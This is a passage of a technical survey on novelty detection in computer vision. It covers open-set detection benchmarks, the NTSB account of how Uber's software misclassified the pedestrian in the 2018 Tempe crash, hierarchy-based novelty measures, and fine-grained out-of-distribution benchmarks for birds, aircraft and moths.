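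Suppose a street scene contains a known car with two visible tyres and an unknown scooter. A detector marks the scooter and one tyre as unknown objects. If tyres don't count as objects, the detector has found the only unknown object, but one of its two marks is wrong. If they do count, both marks are right, but it has missed one of three unknown objects. The score depends on whether tyres count as objects, which the task does not specify.

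Earlier studies of OSOD-II mostly avoided this problem by counting how often detectors gave unknown objects a known label. Hosoya and colleagues point out that this count excludes the opposite mistake, marking known objects as unknown. The detectors' rankings also changed with the confidence threshold.

OSOD-III avoids the problem by limiting which unfamiliar objects count as novel. For example, an app that identifies animals should flag an unfamiliar animal but ignore an unfamiliar chair. Testers can then measure average precision, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, across all confidence thresholds, into a score where 100 is perfect.

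Hosoya and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and two simple baselines. The baselines mark an object as unknown when its two highest class scores are close. The table shows average precision on unknown objects for the best specialised detector, OpenDet, and the better baseline.

| Superclass | OpenDet | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 33.0 | 41.8 |
| Vehicles | 14.4 | 18.7 |
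| Birds | 27.0 | 24.7 |
| Traffic signs | 9.9 | 4.4 |

Hosoya and colleagues conclude that no method is good enough for practical use. The baseline did well on animals and vehicles, but its rule doesn't distinguish ambiguity from novelty, so it would also classify an unbaked bagel as novel if its scores for "dough" and "bagel" were about equal.

They acknowledge that the choice of superclass is arbitrary and has "no mathematical definition". They expect classes within a reasonable hierarchy to look alike, which should make the unknown ones easier to find. The choice should still depend on the system's purpose. If a car's detector looks only for unknown vehicles, it can get a perfect score while missing an unfamiliar animal in the road.

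### Several superclasses at once

*Open-set object detection* (Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues, 2024) extends OSOD-III to several superclasses, since a real street contains more than one kind of object that matters. Its OpenImagesRoad test has 228,153 road pictures with 50 known and 113 unknown classes. In each superclass, the more common classes are known and the rest are unknown. The training set excludes pictures with unknown objects. The researchers also deleted classes for parts of objects, such as clothing, which settles the question about tyres by definition.

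One of their measures counts either "unknown" or a known label from the right superclass as correct, so "airplane" is a correct answer for an unknown helicopter. This measure reversed the ranking of two detectors on pictures that contained only unknown objects. When only "unknown" was correct, OpenDet had an average precision of 45.4, against 9.0 for OW-DETR++, Ammar and colleagues' method. Under the more lenient rule, OpenDet scored 11.7 and OW-DETR++ 37.9. OpenDet's score probably fell because the detector often marked the same object twice, once as unknown and once as a known class, and the extra mark then counted as an error.

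Ammar and colleagues recommend OpenDet for applications that need objects labelled "unknown", and OW-DETR++ for those that only need to locate an object and name its broad class.

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by automated software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A division of Uber had developed the software and installed it in a Volvo, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records in detail how the software classified the woman.

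The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It used the class to assign a likely goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

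| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
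| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its path |

The woman was walking across the road, but the software never predicted that she would cross it. Each time it changed her class, it discarded the evidence of her movement. When it briefly kept her classed as a vehicle or a bicycle, it used the goal for that class and predicted that she would travel along the lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to prevent unnecessary emergency manoeuvres. The car could no longer avoid the collision within the software's braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact. The software sounded an alarm and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman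 at 39 miles per hour.

The label set included "pedestrian", so this was not a case of a missing class. According to the NTSB, the software never used that label because it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A person pushing a bicycle may also look partly like a cyclist, but the NTSB does not give this as the reason.

The software had a label for unknown objects, but using it made the prediction worse because the software assumed these objects were not moving. A more detailed label set might not have helped. A separate class for people pushing bicycles could have given the software another label to switch to, and each switch would again have discarded the woman's earlier positions.

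After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. That version also recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping her earlier positions would have helped on its own.

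The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it identified at Uber were poor assessment of safety risks, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against overreliance on automation. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transportation department did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

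## Can novelty be graded by distance in a class hierarchy?

If a classifier is trained only on beagles and tabby cats, a husky and a teapot are both novel, but the husky is nearer to the known classes. Researchers often measure this difference by how far apart the classes are in a class hierarchy. Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich (2023), in *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection*, point out that without such a measure, the only way to find out how hard a novel class is to detect is to train a network and test it. This takes a lot of computation, and the result depends on the training settings. Distance in a hierarchy can be measured before training, but it can change whenever someone edits the hierarchy.

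### Three measures on a small tree

Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022), in *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, define a label hierarchy as a tree in which every link means "is a kind of". The top node is the root, and the depth of a class is the number of links between it and the root. This example has six nodes:

- animal
  - dog
    - husky
    - beagle
  - cat
    - tabby

Suppose "beagle" and "tabby" are known classes and "husky" is novel. The simplest measure is path length, the number of links on the route between two classes. The route runs through their lowest common ancestor (LCA), so

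path(a, b) = depth(a) + depth(b) − 2 × depth(LCA(a, b))

Husky and beagle both have a depth of 2, and their lowest common ancestor, "dog", has a depth of 1. The path length is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. The lowest common ancestor of husky and tabby is "animal", which has a depth of 0, so their path length is 4.

Hop distance counts only the steps up from the novel class u, and it uses whichever known class k needs the fewest:

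hops(u) = min over k of [depth(u) − depth(LCA(u, k))]

The parent of "husky" is "dog", which contains the known class "beagle", so the husky is one hop from its nearest ancestor containing a known class. If "beagle" were not a known class, that ancestor would be "animal", two hops away.

Path length and hop distance ignore how broad the common ancestor is. Lin similarity takes this into account through information content, IC(c) = −log p(c). Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, take p(c) to be the share of the hierarchy's nodes that belong to c. A broad class therefore has low information content, and the root has none. The similarity of two classes is

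Lin(a, b) = 2 × IC(LCA(a, b)) / (IC(a) + IC(b))

The similarity ranges from 0 for classes that share only the root to 1 for identical classes. The "dog" subtree contains three of the six nodes, including "dog" itself, so the information content of "dog" is log 2. The information content of each breed is log 6. The similarity of husky and beagle is therefore log 2 / log 6 = 0.39, and that of husky and tabby is 0.

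Now suppose an editor inserts "working dog" between "dog" and "husky".

| Husky compared with | Path length | Hops up from husky | Lin similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle, original tree | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Beagle, with "working dog" | 3 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Tabby, original tree | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Tabby, with "working dog" | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The husky is now as many hops from the beagle as it used to be from the tabby, although no photograph has changed.

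Lin similarity can change even when the edit is in another branch. If the editor adds "Siamese" under "cat" instead of inserting "working dog", the "dog" subtree contains three of seven nodes rather than three of six, and the similarity of husky and beagle rises from 0.39 to 0.44.

Some hierarchies, such as WordNet, also allow a class to have several parents, though Santurkar and colleagues removed this feature for their BREEDS tests. Suppose the editor adds "pet" under "animal" in the original tree and lists "husky" and "tabby" there too, while keeping them in their old places. The shortest path from husky to tabby is now 2, the hop distance is 1, and the Lin similarity, with "pet" as the common ancestor, is 0.44. Husky and beagle have the same values, so the husky is as close to a cat as to another dog by all three measures.

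### Does distance in WordNet predict anything about pictures?

Sariyildiz and colleagues used Lin similarity to build ImageNet-CoG, which tests how useful a network's features are for learning new classes. They started with the ImageNet-21K classes that are not in ImageNet-1K and removed every ancestor of an ImageNet-1K class. This and other filters left 5,146 classes. They ranked these by similarity to the most similar ImageNet-1K class and divided the ranked list into five levels of 1,000 classes.

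For each level, Sariyildiz and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on features from a network trained only on ImageNet-1K. With a ResNet-50, accuracy was 75.8% on the known classes, 67.9% on the nearest level and 63.1% on the next. Because the distant levels might contain classes that are harder to tell apart, they also retrained the whole network on each level. The ImageNet-1K features fell further behind the retrained ones as distance grew, which suggests that distance from the known classes itself makes the features work less well.

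They then ranked the same classes by a similarity computed from their names and descriptions. The levels based on WordNet were harder, especially the three most distant. WordNet distances therefore partly reflect how classes look, despite the hierarchy's faults.

Closeness to known classes can make a new class easier to learn but harder to detect. Features that distinguish known dog breeds help a network learn a new breed from labelled examples. Without those examples, the same features can lead the network to score the new breed highly as a known one. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, call this the "familiarity trap".

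### Distance to every known class or only the closest

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, applied WordNet distance to detection in their Semantic Shift Benchmark. For each candidate class in ImageNet-21K, they summed the path lengths to all 1,000 known classes. They then sorted the candidates by this total and selected 1,000 near classes as the hard test set (SSB-hard) and 1,000 far classes as the easy one (SSB-easy).

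Ranking novel classes by the sum of their distances to the known classes can give the opposite order from ranking them by the smallest distance. Suppose novel class A is at distance 2 from one known class and 10 from the other nine, while novel class B is at distance 8 from all ten. B is more novel by smallest distance (8 versus 2), but A is more novel by the sum (92 versus 80).

| Novel class | Sum of distances | Smallest distance |
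|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 9 × 10 = 92 | 2 |
| B | 10 × 8 = 80 | 8 |

B is nearer by the sum of the distances, and A is nearer by the smallest distance. The smallest distance makes more sense for predicting how hard a class is to detect, because detectors based on the softmax or Max-Logit score accept a picture when its score for any single known class is high enough. A strong resemblance to one known class can cause a mistake even if the other nine are very different.

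The sum also tends to be smaller for classes near the top of the tree, whichever classes are known. In the original animal tree, suppose the known classes are "beagle", "tabby" and a second cat breed, "Siamese". The husky's distances add up to 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. For a novel class "bird", placed directly under "animal", they add up to 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The bird therefore counts as nearer to the known classes than the husky does, even though the husky and the beagle are both dogs.

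Vaze and colleagues graded each novel bird species by its closest known class rather than by a sum, so "hard" means different things in different parts of the same benchmark.

### Birds, aircraft and a single axis of variation

The Semantic Shift Benchmark was designed to use label sets with a clear rule for what counts as one class, so it includes birds, cars and aircraft. Its paper illustrates the need for such a rule with a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats that then receives pictures of a poodle and a Sphynx cat. Two training classes are too few to show whether the classifier should sort by breed or only separate dogs from cats.

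Vaze and colleagues use datasets in which all classes are variants of one broad category. If the classes are 100 bird species, species is clearly what separates them, and the network has many examples from which to learn the difference. The researchers call this a single "axis of semantic variation". One older test instead trains a network on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks, then counts bees and babies as novel. The novel pictures differ from the training pictures in many ways, including low-level ones that have nothing to do with class.

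A good reason to prefer fine-grained tests is that a detector is less likely to succeed on them by responding to the wrong difference. The designers still had to choose species over genera or subspecies, but their choice is much easier to infer from 100 examples than from two.

The bird test uses visual attributes in place of a hierarchy. Its source, a collection of pictures of 200 species, records which of 312 attributes each picture shows, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. For each species i, Vaze and colleagues made a vector m_i of how often each attribute appears and scaled it to unit length. The similarity of species i and j is the dot product m_i · m_j, which is high when the same attributes are common in both. They graded each novel species by its highest similarity to any known species. They also tried a million random choices of 100 known species and kept the one that made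 the test hardest, so the results are probably worse than an ordinary random split would give.

The aircraft test uses a hierarchy of manufacturer, family and variant. If the Airbus A330-200 is a known class, the A330-300 is a hard novel class because it belongs to the same family. A variant from a manufacturer with no known classes is an easy one. For cars, the researchers compared the make, model, type and year in each class name, but they concede that these attributes don't always reflect how similar two cars look.

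The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-50 with the Max-Logit score. For birds and aircraft, the hard set includes classes of medium difficulty.

| Known classes | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 78.7% | 72.8% |
| Birds | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% | 82.3% |

Near classes are harder to detect in every row. The number of novel classes had much less effect. When Vaze and colleagues chose novel ImageNet classes at random and increased their number from 1,000 to 10,000, AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points. An older measure of difficulty, "openness", depends only on the number of known and novel classes, so it omits the more important factor, which is how near the novel classes are to the known ones.

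The ImageNet row is the least reliable. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many pictures in both of its test sets show known classes. The smaller gap in that row could come from this contamination, the use of summed distances or WordNet itself.

### Known-class and novel-class granularity

"Fine-grained novelty detection" can mean that the known classes are finely divided or that the novel classes closely resemble them, and Fleischmann and colleagues separate the two. The known classes are coarse in CIFAR-10, which puts all airplanes in one class, and fine in a dataset that divides aircraft into about 100 variants. Researchers can test a classifier trained on either dataset on house numbers, which are far from its known classes, or on novel classes that are much closer.

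A coarse label set limits how near a novel class can be, although Fleischmann and colleagues describe the two kinds of granularity as independent. An unlisted variant of the Boeing 747 is a very near novel class for the aircraft classifier. In CIFAR-10, the same variant belongs to the known class "airplane", so the nearest possible novel class is something other than an airplane.

Fleischmann and colleagues held out whole manufacturers, whole families and single variants from the aircraft dataset to vary only how close the novel classes were to the known ones. They trained each network on the remaining variants and tested it on all three groups. The table gives AUROC for the softmax score with three training methods. MixOE-Cut also trains on blends of known and unrelated pictures, and TernaryMixOE adds blends of two known pictures.

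| Training | New manufacturer | New family | New variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 88.4% | 75.4% |
| MixOE-Cut | 94.9% | 90.5% | 79.3% |
| TernaryMixOE | 93.6% | 88.8% | 80.8% |

The hierarchy ranks the three groups correctly by difficulty, but its steps are far from equal, so two steps don't mean twice as much novelty as one. With ordinary training, AUROC falls by less than a point between a new manufacturer and a new family, then by 13 points between a new family and a new variant. The best method also changes with distance, since TernaryMixOE beats MixOE-Cut only on new variants.

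A repeat of the test used satellite pictures of ships. With ordinary training, AUROC was 89.5% for civilian ships when the known classes were military, and 76.9% for a held-out class called "other military". As expected, the more distant class was again easier to detect. But a catch-all class like "other military" may contain ships that have little in common, so its place in a hierarchy is a weaker guide to how near it is to the known classes.

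A detector's own score could also grade novelty, if it rose from known aircraft to unknown aircraft to things that are not aircraft. This would help a system that first finds aircraft in a picture of an airport and then identifies them. If the first stage mistakes part of a jetway for an aircraft, the system should discard that detection, but an unknown aircraft may deserve attention.

Fleischmann and colleagues measured how often a picture of a dog, car or scene received a higher novelty score than a held-out aircraft. This happened 82% of the time with ordinary training and 100% with outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about unrelated pictures. But outlier exposure scored only 72.6% at separating new aircraft variants from known ones, which was worse than ordinary training. A score can therefore separate far novelty from near novelty perfectly and still be poor at separating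 near novelty from the known classes.

### Hierarchies with uneven levels

Counting links works best if classes at the same depth are about equally specific. Cole and colleagues call such a hierarchy consistent, and they give an example of an inconsistent one from Open Images, a large photograph collection. "Limousine" is four steps below the root, under "vehicle", "land vehicle" and "car". "Bicycle wheel" and "human ear" are each one step below the root, although they are no less specific. A bicycle wheel is therefore two links from a human ear, the same distance as a limousine is from any other class directly under "car".

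Cole and colleagues make the same criticism of ImageNet's hierarchy, and their experiments support it indirectly. They trained networks on class labels alone and used them to locate the object in each picture. Then they replaced each label with its parent, its grandparent and so on, and trained again. On animals with biological labels, coarser labels improved the location score by 5.1 points with one standard method and 6.6 points with another, though the score dropped with the very coarsest labels. Coarser labels also helped on birds and aircraft, but not on ImageNet. This would be expected if a single step up in ImageNet's hierarchy sometimes merges a few similar classes and sometimes many different ones. But ImageNet differs from the other datasets in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of its branches would be.

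The biological hierarchy that Cole and colleagues use has seven levels: species, genus, family, order, class, phylum and kingdom. Every species is at the same depth, so the path length between two species is always twice the number of steps up to their nearest common ancestor. Adding a level between genus and family in every branch could separate species that were tied in distance, but it could never reverse the order of two species, as adding "working dog" to a single branch can. But equal depth doesn't guarantee that a genus of birds is as broad as a genus of beetles.

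### Birds and insects at seven distances

Lang and colleagues used this kind of hierarchy to build iNat2021-OSR from a collection of 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They made one test with 745 known species of birds and another with 1,501 known species of insects. Every other species in the collection became a novel class, graded by its hop distance to the closest known species.

| Hops | Narrowest group shared with a known species | Novel species, bird test | Novel species, insect test |
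|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genus | 297 | 505 |
| 2 | Family | 180 | 333 |
| 3 | Order | 170 | 99 |
| 4 | Class (birds or insects) | 94 | 88 |
| 5 | Phylum | 930 | 226 |
| 6 | Kingdom (animals) | 2,972 | 2,636 |
| 7 | Domain (plants and fungi are novel) | 4,607 | 4,587 |

They trained their networks from scratch. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet would have been easier, but 269 of ImageNet's classes are wild animals that may overlap with the supposedly novel species.

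With the Max-Logit score, the AUROC at one hop was 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. The detector therefore misranked almost one in three pairs of known and novel bird pictures. Averaging the outputs of five networks raised the figures only to 70.1% and 78.0%. Detection generally improved with distance, but it worsened from six hops to seven, where the novel pictures show plants and fungi.

Lang and colleagues suggest that plants were not new to the networks because they often appear behind the birds and insects in the training pictures. This is plausible, although they did not test it by removing the backgrounds. If they are right, a class can be far from the training classes in the hierarchy and still have little visual novelty. In the hierarchy, a leaf is further from a robin than a snail is, but photographs of birds contain many more leaves than snails.

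The best detector also depends on distance. The Max-Logit score was best from one hop to six, but at seven hops a score based on disagreement between five separately trained networks did better. A nearest-neighbour detector was worst at both one hop and seven. Researchers who test only on distant classes could therefore choose a detector that is second-best for the near classes they are likely to meet in practice.

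### Finer labels on the same pictures

The merged-dog experiment by Long and colleagues changed both the labels and the training pictures, so it could not isolate the effect of label granularity. Lang and colleagues changed only the labels on a fixed set of bird pictures, training separate networks to recognise species, genera, families or orders. They compared these networks at distances of up to four hops in the class hierarchy.

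In each case, the baseline was a network trained on labels at the same level as the test. A network trained on genus labels reached an AUROC of 76.0% at two hops, where the novel birds belong to new genera. Family labels gave 77.4% at three hops, and order labels gave 73.2% at four. Finer labels improved all three results, and species labels were always the best, even for detecting birds from new orders.

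The likely reason is that species labels make a network learn more about how birds differ. The species network was also more accurate at naming the order of known birds, once the researchers converted its species answers to orders. Vaze and colleagues had found that accuracy on known classes and AUROC on novel ones rise together, with a correlation of 0.95 across several older tests. Class size may also contribute, because the pictures are spread about evenly over species but not over orders, some of which contain many more species than others.

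It can therefore help to train a detector on finer labels than the ones it has to report. For example, an app that only reports a bird's order could still learn from species labels.

### Training for and against the hierarchy

Lang and colleagues next asked whether a network should learn the hierarchy itself. In one method, the network has an extra set of outputs for each coarser level and learns to predict species, genus, family and so on together. If L_0 is the loss for species and L_1 to L_T are the losses for the coarser levels, training minimises

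L_0 + L_1 + … + L_T

The opposite method makes the features useful for telling species apart but bad for predicting the coarser groups. The extra outputs still learn to predict genus and family as well as they can. But when their corrections reach the part of the network that produces the features, the sign is reversed, so the features change in the direction that makes those predictions worse. For the features, the training goal is to minimise

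L_0 − λ(L_1 + … + L_T)

where λ sets the strength of the effect. The idea is that if a network recognises a species of gull mainly by features that all gulls share, it will also be confident about a gull it has never seen. Discouraging shared features should make it rely more on details specific to each species.

The table shows the AUROC at one hop, averaged over five networks. The standard deviation across networks was 0.3 to 0.5 points.

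| Training | Birds | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| For the hierarchy | 69.3% | 76.6% |
| Against the hierarchy | 69.9% | 76.6% |

Training against the hierarchy improved detection by one or two points at one hop and worsened it at longer distances. Training for the hierarchy helped almost as much with birds and just as much with insects, so the table only weakly supports the idea that shared features cause the problem. Measurements of the features are stronger evidence, because training against the hierarchy moved novel species away from known species of the same genus, while training for it moved the two closer together.

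Higher values of the strength λ reduced accuracy on known species and eventually worsened detection too. Training with the hierarchy also lowered the AUROC at one hop for the detector based on disagreement between networks, from 67.0% to 66.1% for birds and from 74.6% to 72.0% for insects.

### Moths from near and far

Near novelty is a practical problem in insect monitoring, because scientists have described fewer than a fifth of insect species. Cameras that attract moths with ultraviolet light can photograph them for months, and some of those moths may belong to undescribed species. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) is a test for this situation that covers northeastern North America, western Europe and Central America. In each region, the known classes are moth species with many photographs.

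The first group of novel classes is other moths recorded in or just outside the region, which stand in for undiscovered local species. The second is moths found in Australia, which stand in for species that people might introduce. The third is other insects and some arachnids. Chen and colleagues expected local species to be the hardest because they tend to be close relatives of the known ones. The table gives the share of novel species that are one hop from a known species, meaning in the same genus, and the AUROC of the softmax score.

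| Region | Local moths at one hop | Australian moths at one hop | AUROC, local moths | AUROC, Australian moths | AUROC, non-moths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | 75% | 12% | 86.7% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| Western Europe | 71% | 17% | 86.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| Central America | 45% | 3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 89.0% |

The groups are in the expected order within each region, but hop distance poorly predicts how detection difficulty differs between regions. Central America has the smallest share of local moths at one hop, yet its local moths are no easier to detect. Its network was trained on about 72,000 pictures of 636 species, compared with about 870,000 pictures of 2,497 species in North America, so weaker training may have cancelled out the advantage of distance.

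The order within a region can also change with the training method. Chen and colleagues trained some networks with extra moth species as examples of novelty. One of these networks, for North America, scored 95.1% on Australian moths but 92.5% on non-moths, which are further away in the hierarchy. For Central America, they compared training with extra moths to training with TinyImageNet pictures. Training with moths scored higher on local moths (90.1% against 85.3%) but lower on non-moths (91.3% against 93.9%). Detectors seem to work best on novelty that resembles the examples they trained on.

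Chen and colleagues also checked whether the detector was responding to the background. On a sample of pictures, the softmax score's AUROC was 80.0%. It fell to 76.0% when they masked the background and to 46.6% when they masked the moth, so most of the useful information came from the moth.

The researchers then tested the detectors on 197 pictures from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, showing 133 species absent from the training data. Of these species, 59 are probably undescribed, because their DNA differs by more than 1.5% from the closest record in a reference database. Detectors that did well on the local moths of Central America also tended to find more of the Panamanian species when false alarms were allowed on 5% of known moths. This supports using neighbouring species as stand-ins for undiscovered ones, though 197 pictures is a small sample.

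The latest results on the Central American test are much higher. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 95.8% for local moths, 98.7% for Australian moths and 99.1% for non-moths. Local moths are still the hardest, but the differences between the groups have shrunk. Much of the improvement probably comes from a newer network and larger images, since a version without any of the method's additions scored 92.9% on local moths.

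CUBE treats an unknown moth as a possible impostor of the few known species it most resembles. Each known species c has its usual raw number z_c and a second number e_c, which stands for "looks like this species but isn't". The probability that a picture shows an impostor of species c is

exp(e_c) / (exp(z_c) + exp(e_c))

During training, the system finds the known species that each extra moth most resembles and raises the second number only for those. This resembles grading novelty by the smallest distance instead of the sum. Teaching the network to be less confident about extra moths that resemble known species alone raised the local AUROC from 92.9% to 94.9%, and adding the species-specific outputs raised it to 95.6%. But linking each extra moth to ten known species worked as well as linking it to one, so the experiment doesn't show that only the closest species matters.

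Tan and colleagues also tested a version that uses each photograph's location. It raised the AUROC for Australian moths from 98.7% to 99.7%, but lowered it for the Panamanian pictures from 96.1% to 95.7%. Most photographs of Australian moths presumably come from Australia, so their coordinates alone would distinguish them from moths photographed in Central America. Location would not help the detector flag an Australian species that had spread to Panama, because the moths would be photographed there.

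## Can novelty be graded without a hierarchy?

Distance in a hierarchy depends on where someone placed each class, so some researchers have looked for measures that need no hierarchy. Long, Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed the semantic difference space, argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) that the yes-or-no question behind most tests, whether an input is novel, has no precise answer. They suggest that benchmarks should instead measure how much an input differs from the known data.

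### The heap argument

Their argument borrows the sorites paradox. One grain of wheat is not a heap. Adding one grain to something that isn't a heap doesn't seem to make it a heap, so two grains are not a heap either, nor are three. Repeating this step often enough leads to the false conclusion that a million grains are not a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC, and attributes it to words with blurred boundaries, such as "bald" and "tall".

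Long and colleagues treat "novel" as another such word, because no particular amount of difference from the known data makes a familiar picture novel. Guérin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, citing evidence that even ordinary test pictures lie outside the region that the training pictures enclose. Only the training pictures are then clearly in-distribution, and anyone who builds a test set has to make a subjective choice about the rest.

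Long and colleagues' examples are less persuasive than the argument. They found that existing tests counted "African bush elephant" as novel although "African elephant" was a known class, and counted a picture labelled "athlete" as novel although it showed a known class, "T-shirt". Neither case has a blurred boundary. A bush elephant is a kind of African elephant, and the T-shirt is plainly in the picture, so a careful audit could correct both. The heap argument better fits a gradual change, such as dough turning into a bagel.

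A sorites series also needs a single scale, such as the number of grains. Pictures differ in many ways at once, so grading novelty in a benchmark requires choosing which differences to measure.

### Splitting CLIP's features in two

Long and colleagues use two scales, one for what an image shows and one for how it looks. Large image datasets seldom have labels for style or lighting, but captions that vary in either are easy to write. The researchers therefore learn from text how to separate the two kinds of difference, using CLIP's embeddings of captions and images.

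They multiply each list f, which has l numbers, by a square matrix W. The first half of the result is the semantic part and the second half is the covariate part:

f_sem = the first l/2 numbers of f · W

f_cov = the last l/2 numbers of f · W

Training keeps W close to orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects the lists without changing the distances between them. The two halves together therefore lose no information.

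Each training step uses three captions. For example, the standard caption might be "a photo of a husky", the second "a sketch of a husky" and the third "a photo of a teapot". In the semantic half, the two huskies should be closer together than the two photos. Training therefore reduces

L_sem = dist(standard, new style) − dist(standard, new object) + α

where dist is the cosine distance, based on the angle between two lists, and α is a fixed margin. A second loss does the reverse in the covariate half, where the two photos should be closer. The object names come from the ImageNet-21K labels, and the styles come from caption templates that CLIP's creators had already written for classification.

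The researchers then applied the same matrix to pictures. To check the split, they classified each ImageNet-1K picture by finding the class name with the most similar features. Accuracy was 70.1% with CLIP's full features, 67.5% with the semantic half and 7.3% with the covariate half. The semantic half therefore keeps most of the information about classes, but the covariate half keeps some too, since guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

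The semantic shift of a test picture x is its distance to the closest known picture k:

D_sem(x) = min over k of dist(x_sem, k_sem)

In practice, the researchers use the tenth-closest picture, because a single close match may be accidental. They measure covariate shift the same way, using the other half.

Long and colleagues applied both measures to 11.6 million ImageNet-21K pictures, with ImageNet-1K as the known data, and divided each scale into eight levels. The resulting 64 subsets make up the IS-OOD benchmark (for "incremental shift"). Low semantic levels contain pictures of animal subspecies, for example, and high ones contain pictures of objects such as gaskets. The largest subset has 840,241 pictures, the one with the highest semantic and lowest covariate shift has 898, and the one with the lowest semantic and highest covariate shift has none. They conclude that unfamiliar content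 and unfamiliar looks tend to occur together in ImageNet-21K. An imperfect split between the two halves could also contribute to this pattern.

### How detectors respond to increasing shift

Long and colleagues ran eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, testing one subset at a time against pictures of known classes. They report that most detectors gained nearly 40 points of AUROC between the lowest semantic level and the highest. The table gives the average change in AUROC per level, taken from a straight line fitted to the results. The middle column shows the semantic change multiplied by seven, the number of steps from the first level to the eighth.

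| Detector | Change per semantic level | Over seven steps | Change per covariate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | +6.6 | +46 | −2.2 |
| Softmax score | +5.6 | +39 | −2.0 |
| ASH | +5.6 | +39 | −1.7 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | +37 | −0.5 |
| DICE (keeps only the most important weights in the last layer) | +4.5 | +32 | −1.3 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | +25 | −2.0 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | +9 | −0.6 |
| RankFeat (removes the strongest pattern from the features) | +0.8 | +6 | +0.8 |

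GradNorm and RankFeat barely improved. Long and colleagues suspect that these two detectors respond to simple visual features that CLIP does not extract. If so, the scale cannot grade the differences these detectors respond to.

The mix of levels in a test can change which detector looks better. On ImageNet-21K as a whole, GradNorm beat the softmax score by 70.1% to 68.0%. On the subsets with larger semantic shifts, the softmax score beat GradNorm by 79.5% to 73.0%. Long and colleagues attribute the general improvement on those subsets to fewer labelling problems, but truly novel classes are also easier to detect when they are less like the known ones, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

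Because ImageNet-21K has few unusual styles, the researchers also generated 320,000 pictures in 51 styles, such as stained glass and pixel art. On these, GradNorm gained 2.9 points per semantic level, compared with 2.3 for the softmax score. Its weak response to semantic shift therefore depends on the pictures as well as the detector. Long and colleagues point out that GradNorm tends to flag pictures whose softmax values are evenly spread, which can happen when a picture contains several objects. Many ImageNet-21K pictures contain several objects, while the generated ones usually show one. The Mahalanobis score gained 2.9 points per covariate level and 2.7 per semantic level, so it responded slightly more to style than to content.

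### Moving similar classes to the known side

In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) keep the division between known and novel classes but base it on similarity of meaning. They wanted to tag pictures from social networks with a classifier trained on the 365 kinds of scene in Places365. This classifier labels ImageNet's "alp" as "mountain" and its "mountain tent" as "campsite". Neither ImageNet class is in Places365, but a user would accept both tags. The researchers therefore count an ImageNet class as known if it is similar enough in meaning to one of the scenes.

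One version averages three similarity measures based on paths in WordNet and tries three thresholds, T40, T45 and T50. In another, people judge by hand, counting an object as known if it typically belongs to a listed scene, as a bed belongs to a bedroom. The table shows the number of ImageNet classes treated as known and the AUROC of three detectors. OODL is a separate classifier that learns what the network's features look like for known pictures.

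| Rule for known classes | Known ImageNet classes | Softmax score | Max-Logit | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name as a scene | 32 (left out of the test) | 64.4% | 69.8% | 71.3% |
| WordNet, T40 | 56 | 64.0% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
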